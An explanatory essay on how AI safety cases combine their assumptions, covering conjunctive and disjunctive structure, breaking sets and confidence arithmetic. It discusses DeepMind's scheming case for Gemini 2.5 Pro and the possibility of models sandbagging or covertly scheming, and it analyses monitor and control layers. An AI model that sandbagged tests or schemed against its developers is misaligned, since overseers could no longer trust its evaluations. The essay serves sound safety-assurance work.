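# Conjunctive and disjunctive assumptions in AI safety arguments

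## What a safety argument is and what it rests on

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that an AI system will not cause unacceptable harm. A developer makes one when deciding whether to train or release a model, and boards, auditors and regulators then have to judge whether the reasons are good enough. Every safety argument rests on assumptions, such as that a test measured what its designers intended or that nobody will steal the model. Some of these assumptions will probably turn out to be false, and whether the argument still holds depends on how it combines them. A conjunctive argument needs all of its assumptions to be true, while a disjunctive argument needs only one. Most real arguments mix the two.

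Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated context. By this definition, a folder of test results is not a safety case, because it lacks an explanation of why the results show that the system is safe. A record that the developer followed best practice is not one either, because the claim has to be about whether the system is safe. The context also matters, since a model that is safe enough behind a monitored interface may not be safe enough once anyone can download it.

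"Safe enough" needs a threshold, and the examples given vary widely. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set it at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of deployment, which is 10,000 times looser if the deployment lasts one year.

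### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the industry came under the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations, according to the NDA Archives' online history *1960s*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate. One of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*).

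Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. A chemical accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, and from 1984 British regulations required chemical manufacturers to write safety reports. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988 and brought safety cases to the offshore industry. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews the practice in six British industries and finds that, besides the accidents, safety cases spread because technology and ownership were changing quickly and regulators were moving from detailed rules to general goals.

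Wilkinson gives old examples of both styles. A 1965 rule forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 required only that factories securely fence every dangerous part of their machinery, and left operators to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A goal like this gives the operator freedom but leaves the regulator unsure whether the operator has met it, so the operator writes a safety case to argue that it has.

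Safety cases came to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, for much the same reasons. Buhl and colleagues point out that experts have little confidence that any particular list of precautions would make such a system safe, and that a list written today could soon be out of date. AI companies also have most of the relevant expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

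Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for tending to write safety cases after training, from tests on the finished model. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until decommissioning. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to the decisions that made a crash unlikely, not merely to test planes that have not crashed. If the criticism is right, AI safety cases depend unusually heavily on the assumption that the tests are good.

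### The parts of an argument

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that is simple enough to lay out in full. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six people examined the case critically over three months, each working about a day a week.

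The *top claim* is the conclusion that the case has to establish. Here it is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Two *subclaims* support it:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

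If both subclaims are true, the top claim follows.

As *evidence* for the first subclaim, DeepMind cites earlier writing on the subject and its own threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a harm could come about. For the second, it offers evaluations on proxy tasks, which are small exercises that stand in for real situations. The external reviewers thought the stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They thought the tests only weakly supported the broader claim DeepMind needs, that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use. To get from the narrow claim to the broader one, a reader has to assume that a model that fails the tasks also lacks that stealth outside them.

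An *assumption* is anything that must be true for a step of the argument to work. DeepMind states some of its assumptions. One is that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers had to identify other assumptions themselves. DeepMind's case gives no proof that the model performed as well as it could in the tests, rather than *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. It does not specify whether "the model" means the language model alone or the language model with tools and long-term memory attached. It also covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

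The case may also stop holding over time. It depends on the model lacking situational awareness, but DeepMind has a strong reason to build that ability because it makes a product more useful. The reviewers wanted to know what observation would show that the case no longer held.

A safety argument depends on its unstated assumptions as much as on its stated ones, but nobody has been asked to check the unstated ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats doubts about the operating environment as a separate category from doubts about the logic or the evidence. That seems sensible, since an argument can have sound logic and evidence and still concern a setting in which nobody uses the system.

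Developers often draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the strategies for supporting them, and lines lead down to the evidence. The diagram can also show assumptions, but only those that someone thought to include.

The last part is the *defeater*, a specific reason to think that a claim or a step of the argument is wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which describes the method the reviewers used, distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to justify the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The possibility of sandbagging is an undercutting defeater, because if the model may have been holding back, its poor scores are weak evidence of what it can do.

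The reviewers cited ordinary software failures as a rebutting defeater for DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established its claim.

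Even if the part of DeepMind's argument about stealth fails, the argument can still rest on situational awareness. If severe harm requires situational awareness and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it, the top claim follows. But the evidence for this part is also thin. The reviewers judge that the sources DeepMind cites show that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that severe harm requires a "basic" level of it.

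Defeaters rest on assumptions too. For example, the comparison with CrowdStrike holds only if an AI inside Google could reach similarly privileged systems. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that reviewers record each defeater's rationale, underlying assumption and severity, so that others can reopen the question if circumstances change.

### Four kinds of argument

DeepMind's case is an inability argument, one of four kinds that Clymer and colleagues name. In an *inability* argument, the claim is that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. In a *control* argument, the claim is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the claim is that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a *deference* argument, the claim is that the system is safe because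 credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument roughly in this order as their systems grow more powerful. Each move replaces one assumption with others. A developer who turns from inability to control no longer has to assume that the model is weak in general, but still has to show that it is too weak to get past the safeguards, so the control argument still contains an inability argument. A trustworthiness argument does not require the model to be weak, but the developer must assume that its good behaviour in tests will continue in circumstances the tests did not cover, including rare inputs. Deference requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers before developers can rely much on their verdict on any other system.

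A single safety case can use more than one kind of argument, which affects how much damage a defeater does. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the example of an invented robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write the code for its products. They find that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which it could use to build its own control argument, but that frontier developers do not currently supply one. If the company had an inability argument and a control argument, each sufficient by itself, the control argument could still hold even if a defeater invalidated the inability argument.

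### A failed argument and an unsafe system

The failure of a whole safety argument does not show that the system is dangerous. The external reviewers found serious gaps in DeepMind's case, but they did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures rebut a premise of the case, but they only undercut its top claim, by removing a reason to believe it.

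A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Take a valid argument and let *A* stand for "all its assumptions are true". If *A* holds, the system is safe. If it does not, the system may be safe anyway. So

P(safe) = P(*A*) + P(not *A*) × P(safe, given not *A*).

Suppose an assessor gives *A* a probability of 80% and thinks the system would have a 50% chance of being safe if *A* were false. The assessor's confidence that the system is safe is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. If the assessor learns only that one of the assumptions is false, that confidence should fall to 50%. This drop is probably large enough to stop a release, but 50% confidence in safety is far from a belief that the system will do harm.

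Some discoveries are direct evidence against the system's safety. If evaluators catch a model sandbagging, they can no longer use its test results as evidence of what it can't do. They have also seen it deceive its developers, which is much of what a safety case about scheming is meant to rule out. It therefore matters which assumption failed and how.

In older industries, safety cases have not always matched the safety of the systems they describe. Wilkinson reports that inspectors found well-managed installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look better than they were. The second kind of mismatch can be fatal. In September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's original manufacturers had completed a safety case and concluded that it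 was safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks in the safety case had never been properly closed off or mitigated, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. Haddon-Cave also complained more broadly that people wrote such documents assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe, and he recommended calling them "risk cases" instead.

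As Buhl and colleagues describe the rule, a reviewer is supposed to presume that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A failed argument can therefore block a release even when nobody has evidence against the system, and some safe systems will have to wait for a better argument. Buhl and colleagues accept that people might in theory have good grounds for confidence in a system without being able to write an adequate safety case for it, but they find it hard to imagine this in practice.

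## What makes an argument conjunctive, disjunctive or mixed

A reviewer who finds a false assumption in a safety argument needs to know whether the argument still works without it. The reviewer can find out by treating the argument as a function of its assumptions, each of which is either true or false. For each combination of truth values, the argument *holds* if the true assumptions are enough to establish the top claim, and *fails* otherwise.

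A conjunctive argument holds only when all of its assumptions are true. If the assumptions are x₁ to xₙ and ∧ means "and", the function is

x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ … ∧ xₙ.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, borrow an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A developer claims that it will take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five, and they then have to take the system offline within one more day. If any of these steps might not happen, the developer has no argument that it will meet the deadline. The argument also depends on a fourth assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the three steps together get the system offline.

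A disjunctive argument holds as long as one of its assumptions is true. With ∨ for "or", including the case where both are true, the function is

x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₙ.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of human review backing up an automated content filter. If each can catch every harmful output by itself, the claim that none gets out is true as long as one of them works.

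Most arguments fall somewhere between purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive. Suppose a developer runs three monitors and blocks an action when at least two of them object. The claim that the developer will block an attack then holds if any two monitors work. Engineers represent this structure with a "k out of N" gate in *fault trees*, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. An "and" gate is the same as N out of N and an "or" gate is the same as 1 out of N, as Ruijters and Stoelinga note in *Fault Tree Analysis*, so the two pure structures are the ends of a scale.

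A small mixed argument will serve as a running example. A developer wants to deploy an AI agent and claims that it will not cause some particular harm, such as leaking customers' data. There are three assumptions:

- **A**: the agent cannot do the harm.
- **M**: a monitor flags any attempt.
- **R**: staff respond to the flag in time.

The developer argues that the system is safe if A is true, or if M and R are both true, which can be written as A ∨ (M ∧ R). M and R are needed together because an alarm is useless if nobody responds to it, and staff can't respond without an alarm.

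| A | M | R | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true or false | holds |
| false | true | true | holds |
| false | true | false | fails |
| false | false | true | fails |
| false | false | false | fails |

In all of these examples, turning a false assumption into a true one never makes the argument fail. Engineers call a system with this property *coherent*. As Zio (2025) explains in lecture notes on fault trees, replacing a broken component with a working one should not make a coherent system break down. A carelessly written AI safety argument can lack this property. One line of argument may depend on the model being weak, while another depends on the same model being capable enough to check its own work. The assumption "the model is capable" then supports the second line but undermines the first. The author can fix this by stating two separate assumptions, "too weak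 to do the harm" and "good enough to check the work", and acknowledging that they may be hard to satisfy together.

### Breaking sets and sufficient sets

A *sufficient set* is a group of assumptions that, if all true, are enough to make the top claim true, but would not be enough if any one were removed. In the example, {A} is a sufficient set because A is enough by itself. {M, R} is another, because M and R are enough together but neither is enough alone. {A, M} is not a sufficient set, because A is enough without M.

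A *breaking set* is a minimal group of assumptions whose joint failure defeats the argument. In the example, A alone is enough to support the conclusion, and so are M and R together. The argument therefore fails only if A is false and at least one of M and R is also false. Its breaking sets are {A, M} and {A, R}, so it has no single point of failure.

Either list can be worked out from the other. A breaking set must contain at least one member of every sufficient set, or it would leave one intact. Here the sufficient sets are {A} and {M, R}, so a breaking set must contain A and either M or R. *CutSets for ETA and FTA* gives an example of the same shape with one more component. A barrier against accidents works if component 5 works, or if components 6, 7 and 2 all work. The barrier therefore has three breaking sets, each pairing component 5 with one of the others, and an argument with a longer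 chain of assumptions likewise has more breaking sets.

An argument's sufficient sets and breaking sets show whether it is conjunctive, disjunctive or mixed. A conjunctive argument with ten assumptions has one sufficient set, which contains all ten, and ten breaking sets with one assumption each, so the failure of any one assumption breaks the argument. A disjunctive argument with ten assumptions has ten sufficient sets with one assumption each and one breaking set, which contains all ten. An argument that requires at least two of three monitors to work is mixed, because any two monitors form a sufficient set and any two form a breaking set.

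The sets can also reveal weaknesses that are easy to miss in a diagram. Ruijters and Stoelinga analyse a computer that needs one of its two processors and two of its three memory units. Despite this redundancy, the communication bus is a breaking set by itself. So is the power supply, because both processors draw on it. Arguments can have the same weakness when supposedly separate lines of reasoning share an assumption.

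An assumption may also belong to no sufficient set, in which case its failure doesn't weaken the argument. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives this example: life on Mars would make its atmosphere unstable; the atmosphere is not unstable; Mars is an asteroid; therefore there is no life on Mars. The third premise is false, but the argument is just as good without it. A reviewer who has refuted a premise still has to check whether the argument depends on it.

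### The same argument in other words

The developer in the example could also present the argument as two requirements, because "A or (M and R)" is logically the same as "(A or M) and (A or R)". The developer could tell a board that either the agent cannot do the harm or the monitor will flag it, and that either the agent cannot do the harm or staff will respond in time. This version sounds conjunctive, but it holds in the same five rows of the table as the original.

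This kind of rewording is always possible, but it doesn't change an argument's breaking sets or sufficient sets, which depend only on which combinations of assumptions make the argument hold. For example, "A and M and R" has only one sufficient set, however it is worded. A commenter in the online discussion *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* points out that any true-or-false function can be written as groups of "ands" joined by "or", or as groups of "ors" joined by "and", and concludes that the choice is a false dichotomy. That conclusion is right only about the wording.

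Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why this matters in practice. DeepMind joins its two subclaims with "and", so the case looks conjunctive. Written out in full, though, it contains four assumptions:

- Severe harm requires stealth.
- The model lacks that stealth.
- Severe harm requires situational awareness.
- The model lacks situational awareness.

The first two assumptions are enough to support the top claim, and so are the last two. To defeat the argument, a critic has to refute one assumption from each pair. The external reviewers' two complaints about what severe harm requires, one about stealth and one about situational awareness, would together defeat it if both are right. Either complaint alone, if correct, would refute DeepMind's first subclaim, that severe harm requires both abilities, but the other pair of assumptions would still support the conclusion.

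Diagrams can also leave it unclear whether an argument is conjunctive or disjunctive. In Goal Structuring Notation, two boxes below a claim might mean that the claim needs both or that either one is enough. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) says the notation leaves this to expert judgment.

The breaking sets do change when somebody divides up the assumptions differently. If the developer merges M and R into one assumption, "the control system works", the argument becomes purely disjunctive, and its only breaking set is A together with the merged assumption. Splitting an assumption can add breaking sets. The developer probably believes A because the agent failed some tests, but that inference requires both that the tests resembled real use and that the agent was trying. If the developer lists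 these two assumptions in place of A, each forms one breaking set with M and another with R, so the number of breaking sets rises from two to four. The argument is no weaker, because the developer has only listed more of the ways it could fail. A short list of breaking sets can therefore mean that the argument is robust or that the developer has not described its assumptions in enough detail.

### Arguments for safety and arguments for risk

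The logician Augustus De Morgan gave his name to two simple laws. "Not (X and Y)" means the same as "not X, or not Y", and "not (X or Y)" means the same as "not X, and not Y". With ¬ for "not", they give the conditions under which the running example fails:

¬(A ∨ (M ∧ R)) = ¬A ∧ (¬M ∨ ¬R).

In the matching case for risk, the agent can do the harm, and either the monitor misses it or staff respond too late. These two routes to failure are the two breaking sets of the case for safety, so the breaking sets of a case for safety are the sufficient sets of the matching case for risk. "And" and "or" also trade places. If any one of several conditions would keep people safe, disaster requires all of them to fail. If safety requires every condition to hold, one failure is enough for disaster. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) uses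 the same relationship when it describes a success tree as the logical complement of a fault tree.

Debates about AI risk often use "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" without making clear whether they describe risk or safety. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two well-known examples. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith modelled existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as happening only if six conditions are all true. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that any of several conditions could bring catastrophe about. In Carlsmith's model, risk is conjunctive and safety is disjunctive, because preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe. In Soares's, safety is conjunctive, because people have to deal with every condition. A conjunctive structure is therefore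 reassuring in an argument that catastrophe will happen, but worrying in an argument that AI is safe.

The page adds that real disasters mix conjunctive and disjunctive conditions, such as one that occurs if C₁ and C₂ are both true or if C₃ is true. By De Morgan's laws, avoiding this disaster requires C₃ to be false and at least one of C₁ and C₂ to be false. The condition for the disaster has the same logical form as the developer's safety argument, but here C₃ alone is enough to cause harm.

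The swap is exact only if the stated conditions are the only ways to be safe, and they usually are not. The agent in the running example may be able to do the harm and have a broken monitor, yet never try. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) deliberately ignores such possibilities. It treats a claim as false when every line of argument for it rests on a false assumption, and calls this conservative. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to approve a system, but poor for estimating how dangerous the system is.

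The negation of a safety claim is a risk claim, but a failed argument for safety does not establish risk. To establish risk, a reviewer would have to show that the agent can do the harm, that the monitor or the staff would fail, and that the agent would try or somebody would make it try. To defeat the case for safety, the reviewer only has to show that the developer has not established A and has not established at least one of the other two.

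### Safeguards, reasons and coverage

When people praise a safety argument for its "redundancy" or "layers", they may mean that the system has more safeguards than it needs, that the author has more reasons than necessary to believe a claim, or that the system has several safeguards that each deal with some of the threats.

Having redundant safeguards in a system is different from having redundant reasons to believe the system is safe. If two monitors can each stop a given attack, one can break and the attack will still fail. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a case of redundant reasons, the safety case for the software that helps to protect the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. It used a *multi-legged argument*, in which one leg relied on indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system. If the first leg had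 turned out to be worthless, the software would have behaved exactly as before, but people would have had less reason to trust it.

A developer can have redundant safeguards without having redundant reasons to trust them, and vice versa. For example, it might install two excellent monitors but trust both because of one flawed test. Another developer might have three good reasons to trust its only monitor. Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the two kinds of redundancy as close analogues, and compare a two-legged argument to a protection system in which either of two channels can shut down a plant. The comparison is useful for the mathematics, but it can lead readers to mistake a second reason for a second safeguard.

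An author can also fail to use redundancy that the system has. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* distinguishes a "barrier" argument, in which one safeguard backs up another, from a "layered" argument, in which every layer has to meet its own criteria. If a developer makes a layered argument about a system that could tolerate the loss of a layer, the argument fails when any one layer misses its criteria, even though the system may still be safe.

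Partial coverage causes the most trouble, because it looks like redundancy and works more like its opposite. Take a coding agent with a filter on users' prompts and human reviewers who check its code:

| Threat | Prompt filter | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help making a pathogen | stops it | misses it |
| A user asks the agent to hide malware in a product | stops it | stops it |
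| The agent hides malware without being asked | misses it | stops it |

For every threat in the table, there is a layer that stops it. It doesn't follow that there is a layer that stops every threat, and in this case there isn't one. If S(l, t) means that layer l stops threat t, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", the two statements are

∀t ∃l S(l, t) and ∃l ∀t S(l, t).

The statement on the right implies the one on the left, but not the reverse. They differ only in word order, but they give arguments with opposite structures. If each layer stopped every threat, the developer could lose either one and remain safe. With the layers in the table, the developer needs both the filter and the code review, even though both stop the second threat.

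Suppose the developer adds a third layer that stops the first and last threats but misses the second. Each layer now misses a different threat, so any two of the three together stop every threat in the table. The structure has become "two out of three", and the system can lose any one layer, although no layer has improved and none stops every threat alone. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many a system can lose, and a reviewer has to ask which layers stop which threats.

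Arguments of this type also need a complete list of threats. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, call an argument "complementary" when each premise covers part of the goal, for example when each premise deals with one of a system's hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument over two hazards needs at least three parts, because both hazards might occur at once. They suggest that the third part cover "everything else". The argument then depends heavily on the third part, particularly when an intelligent attacker can combine methods.

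### Whether several lines of support form a disjunction

If an author gives two good reasons for the same claim and a reader rejects one, it seems natural to think the other still supports the claim. Guiochet and colleagues call such an argument "alternative". In their example, the claim is that a system is "fit for use", and the two reasons are that its tests were conclusive and that engineers formally verified it. They say that even with no confidence in the tests, the verification preserves some confidence in the claim.

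Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of an argument that some people would read as disjunctive but that they treat as conjunctive. An author wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. The tests did not cover quite enough of the program, so the author adds static analysis, which examines code without running it. On the disjunctive reading, a reader who dislikes the tests can use the analysis instead. Bloomfield and Rushby think of the tests as eliminating some concerns and the analysis as eliminating others, and they accept the conclusion only when both subclaims are sound, along with a "sideclaim" that the two together are enough.

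Confidence works differently in their method. They measure it by the concerns that at least one subclaim eliminates, so a second subclaim can add to it. This is a set union, which logicians associate with "or". They acknowledge in a footnote how far this departs from ordinary probabilistic logic, where a conclusion that needs two uncertain premises is less certain than either. They defend this by saying they use logic to decide whether an argument is sound, and then probability to estimate how much doubt remains.

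Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether independent reasons add up. Hitchcock reports that John Pollock doubted that they do. In Pollock's view, several separate arguments justify a conclusion only as well as the strongest one does, and the testimonies of two witnesses who agree are premises of a single argument. Marcin Selinger holds instead that each new independent argument removes some of the remaining uncertainty. Hitchcock describes this as a conflict of intuitions and knows of no argument that settles it.

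Herd and colleagues avoid part of the problem by separating redundancy in a system from multiple sources of evidence. They allow disjunctive arguments, in which any one premise can support the conclusion, but their example is a system with two alternative measures against a hazard. When several sources of evidence bear on the same claim, they pool the evidence with a different operation, *fusion*. On this scheme, the tests and static analysis in the unreachable-code example would be fused, and Bloomfield and Rushby would be right to deny that the two form a simple "or".

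An example from Bloomfield and Littlewood tests both views. The claim is that a plant's protection software fails fewer than one in 1,000 times it is needed. In the statistical leg of the argument, engineers run 4,603 test demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence in the claim if the test demands are independent and resemble real ones. The other leg is a mathematical proof that the program implements its specification. This shows that the software has no faults, provided that the specification captures what the engineers need.

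Suppose somebody discovers that the specification left out a requirement. The proof now provides little support, but the tests provide as much as before. Guiochet and colleagues' approach would let the tests support the claim on their own. Bloomfield and Rushby would no longer accept the subclaim that the software has no faults, so every claim above it would lose its support and the assessment would stop. The author could then remove the proof and argue from the tests alone, and might well succeed. Both approaches can reach the same conclusion, but Bloomfield and Rushby's requires somebody to examine the remaining evidence before relying on it. This is useful because, as Bloomfield and Littlewood warn, one false assumption may be a sign that people do not understand the system well, which should also make them less sure that the test demands were realistic.

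Suppose instead that the specification was fine but the software failed once during testing. This refutes the proof leg, since software without faults would not have failed. But the claim allows for rare failures, and if the engineers also saw 6,635 demands without a failure, the tests still give 99% confidence in the claim. The disjunctive reading gives the better answer in this case, because the proof leg was meant to show more than the claim required, and its failure does not count against the claim.

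If the software had failed ten times in 4,603 demands, that would be more than two failures per 1,000, which is strong evidence against the claim itself. Discarding the tests as a failed line of argument and relying on the proof would therefore be a bad mistake.

Bloomfield and Littlewood write that people should reject a claim if either leg rejects it, but in one of their calculations the claim is certain as long as either leg's assumption is true. The two rules are consistent because they apply to different events. If a leg's assumption is false, the leg is undercut. It no longer supports the claim, but the other leg may be enough. If a leg's evidence points against the claim, the leg rebuts the claim, and the other leg is enough only if it accounts for that evidence.

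Bloomfield and Rushby's strictness is best justified when each subclaim covers a different threat. They discuss a criticism by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in a study for NASA. If 19 of an argument's 20 subclaims are well supported and one is very weak, most of the methods still give high confidence in the conclusion, because the 19 outweigh the one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under their method, assessors would refuse to accept the weak subclaim and would halt the case before confidence was calculated. This is surely right if each subclaim concerns a different hazard. But if the subclaims are separate reasons to believe the same thing, it is much less obvious why one bad reason should stop the other 19 from counting.

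Applying the strict rule everywhere would also penalize authors for adding evidence. If the developer in the running example listed A, M and R as three subclaims under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, all three would have to be sound, and the breaking sets would change from {A, M} and {A, R} to {A}, {M} and {R}. Adding a control argument to a decent inability argument could then make the safety case easier to defeat, so a developer might leave the control argument out.

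Bloomfield and Rushby's method leaves a way around this, because a single claim can contain an "or". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* follows them in recommending only two rules for deductive steps. One joins several claims with "and", and the other draws a conclusion from a claim and an "if … then" statement. Neither rule turns separate subclaims into alternatives, so an author who wants alternatives has to write them into a claim. The developer could state in one claim that either the agent cannot do the harm, or the monitor will flag any attempt and staff will respond in time. The reviewer would then know that one sound route is enough, and could check whether evidence against one route also counts against the other.

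## How doubt adds up in each structure

An assessor is seldom certain whether an assumption is true. *Confidence* in a claim is the probability the assessor assigns to it, and *doubt* is one minus that probability, so 90% confidence leaves 10% doubt. These numbers are judgments, not measured frequencies. After assigning a confidence to each assumption, the assessor can use probability theory to calculate confidence in the top claim, but the formula depends on how the argument combines its assumptions.

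Bloomfield and Rushby take three subclaims, in which an assessor has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and combine these figures using several rules. Depending on the rule, confidence in the claim that the subclaims support ranges from 0.55 to 0.997, which leaves between 45% and 0.3% doubt.

### When the argument needs every claim

Suppose the conclusion needs all three subclaims. If they are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells the assessor nothing about the others, their confidences multiply:

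0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612.

The conclusion is less certain than the weakest subclaim, and each further subclaim lowers it again unless that subclaim is certain.

If the assessor does not know how the subclaims are related, the product may be too high or too low, but the doubts still set a limit. The argument fails if at least one subclaim is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The doubt in the conclusion is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2, or 0.45, and the confidence is at least 0.55. Writing d for the doubt in each of n subclaims gives

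confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

or zero if the doubts add up to more than one. This is the *sum of doubts* rule, which mathematicians know as a Fréchet bound.

Adams and Levine state the same limit as a theorem about deduction. The uncertainty of a sound inference's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A very doubtful conclusion can therefore follow from nearly certain premises only if there are many of them. They mention the lottery paradox as an example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose. The 0.1% doubts about the 1,000 tickets add up to 100%, and the conclusion that every ticket will lose is certainly false.

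The lottery reaches the limit because no two tickets can both win, so the doubts never overlap. At the other extreme, the doubts overlap as much as possible, and the conclusion is as probable as its least probable premise, which would be 0.8 for the three subclaims.

Safety arguments often describe steps that depend on earlier ones. The assessor then has to judge how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply those figures:

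P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given first and second).

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, confidence in the first subclaim is 0.9. If it is true, confidence in the second rises from 0.85 to 0.89, and if both are true, confidence in the third rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The result is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, or 0.761. This *conditional chain* is correct for any conjunction, and it reduces to the simple product when the truth of earlier steps doesn't change confidence in later ones. People may also give conditional figures without noticing. Someone asked how likely staff are to respond to an alarm in time will probably imagine that the alarm has already sounded.

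### When one line of support is enough

A disjunctive argument fails only if all its lines of support fail. If the lines are independent, their doubts multiply, a rule Bloomfield and Rushby call the *product of doubts*. The doubt left by the three subclaims is then 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003, so confidence is 0.997.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because lines that look separate may share an assumption. Without independence, the assessor can count only on the strongest line, which gives a confidence of 0.9, because the other two might fail whenever that line does.

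The gap between these two rules widens as confidence falls. Bloomfield and Rushby take two subclaims with 49% confidence each. If the subclaims are independent, the confidence that at least one is true is 74%. It falls to 49% if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, and rises to 98% if they are never true together.

Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by confidence in a side claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that testing rules out unreachable code and 90% confident that static analysis does. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. If the assessor is 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough, the final figure is about 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because the calculation assigns no confidence to the conclusion when the side claim is false, even though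 the assessor could still rely on the tests.

### When each claim covers a different threat

Sometimes each subclaim concerns a different threat, as when a prompt filter deals with malicious users and code review deals with a misbehaving agent. Suppose exactly one of three threats will arise and nobody knows which. The assessor should then weight each confidence by the chance that its threat is the one that arises:

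w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, where the weights add up to one.

With equal weights, the three subclaims give the ordinary average, 0.85. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they give 0.865.

Bloomfield and Rushby also put numbers on their two-hazard example. They attribute 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. They then multiply by 99% confidence that the list is complete and its parts do not overlap, which gives 89.6%.

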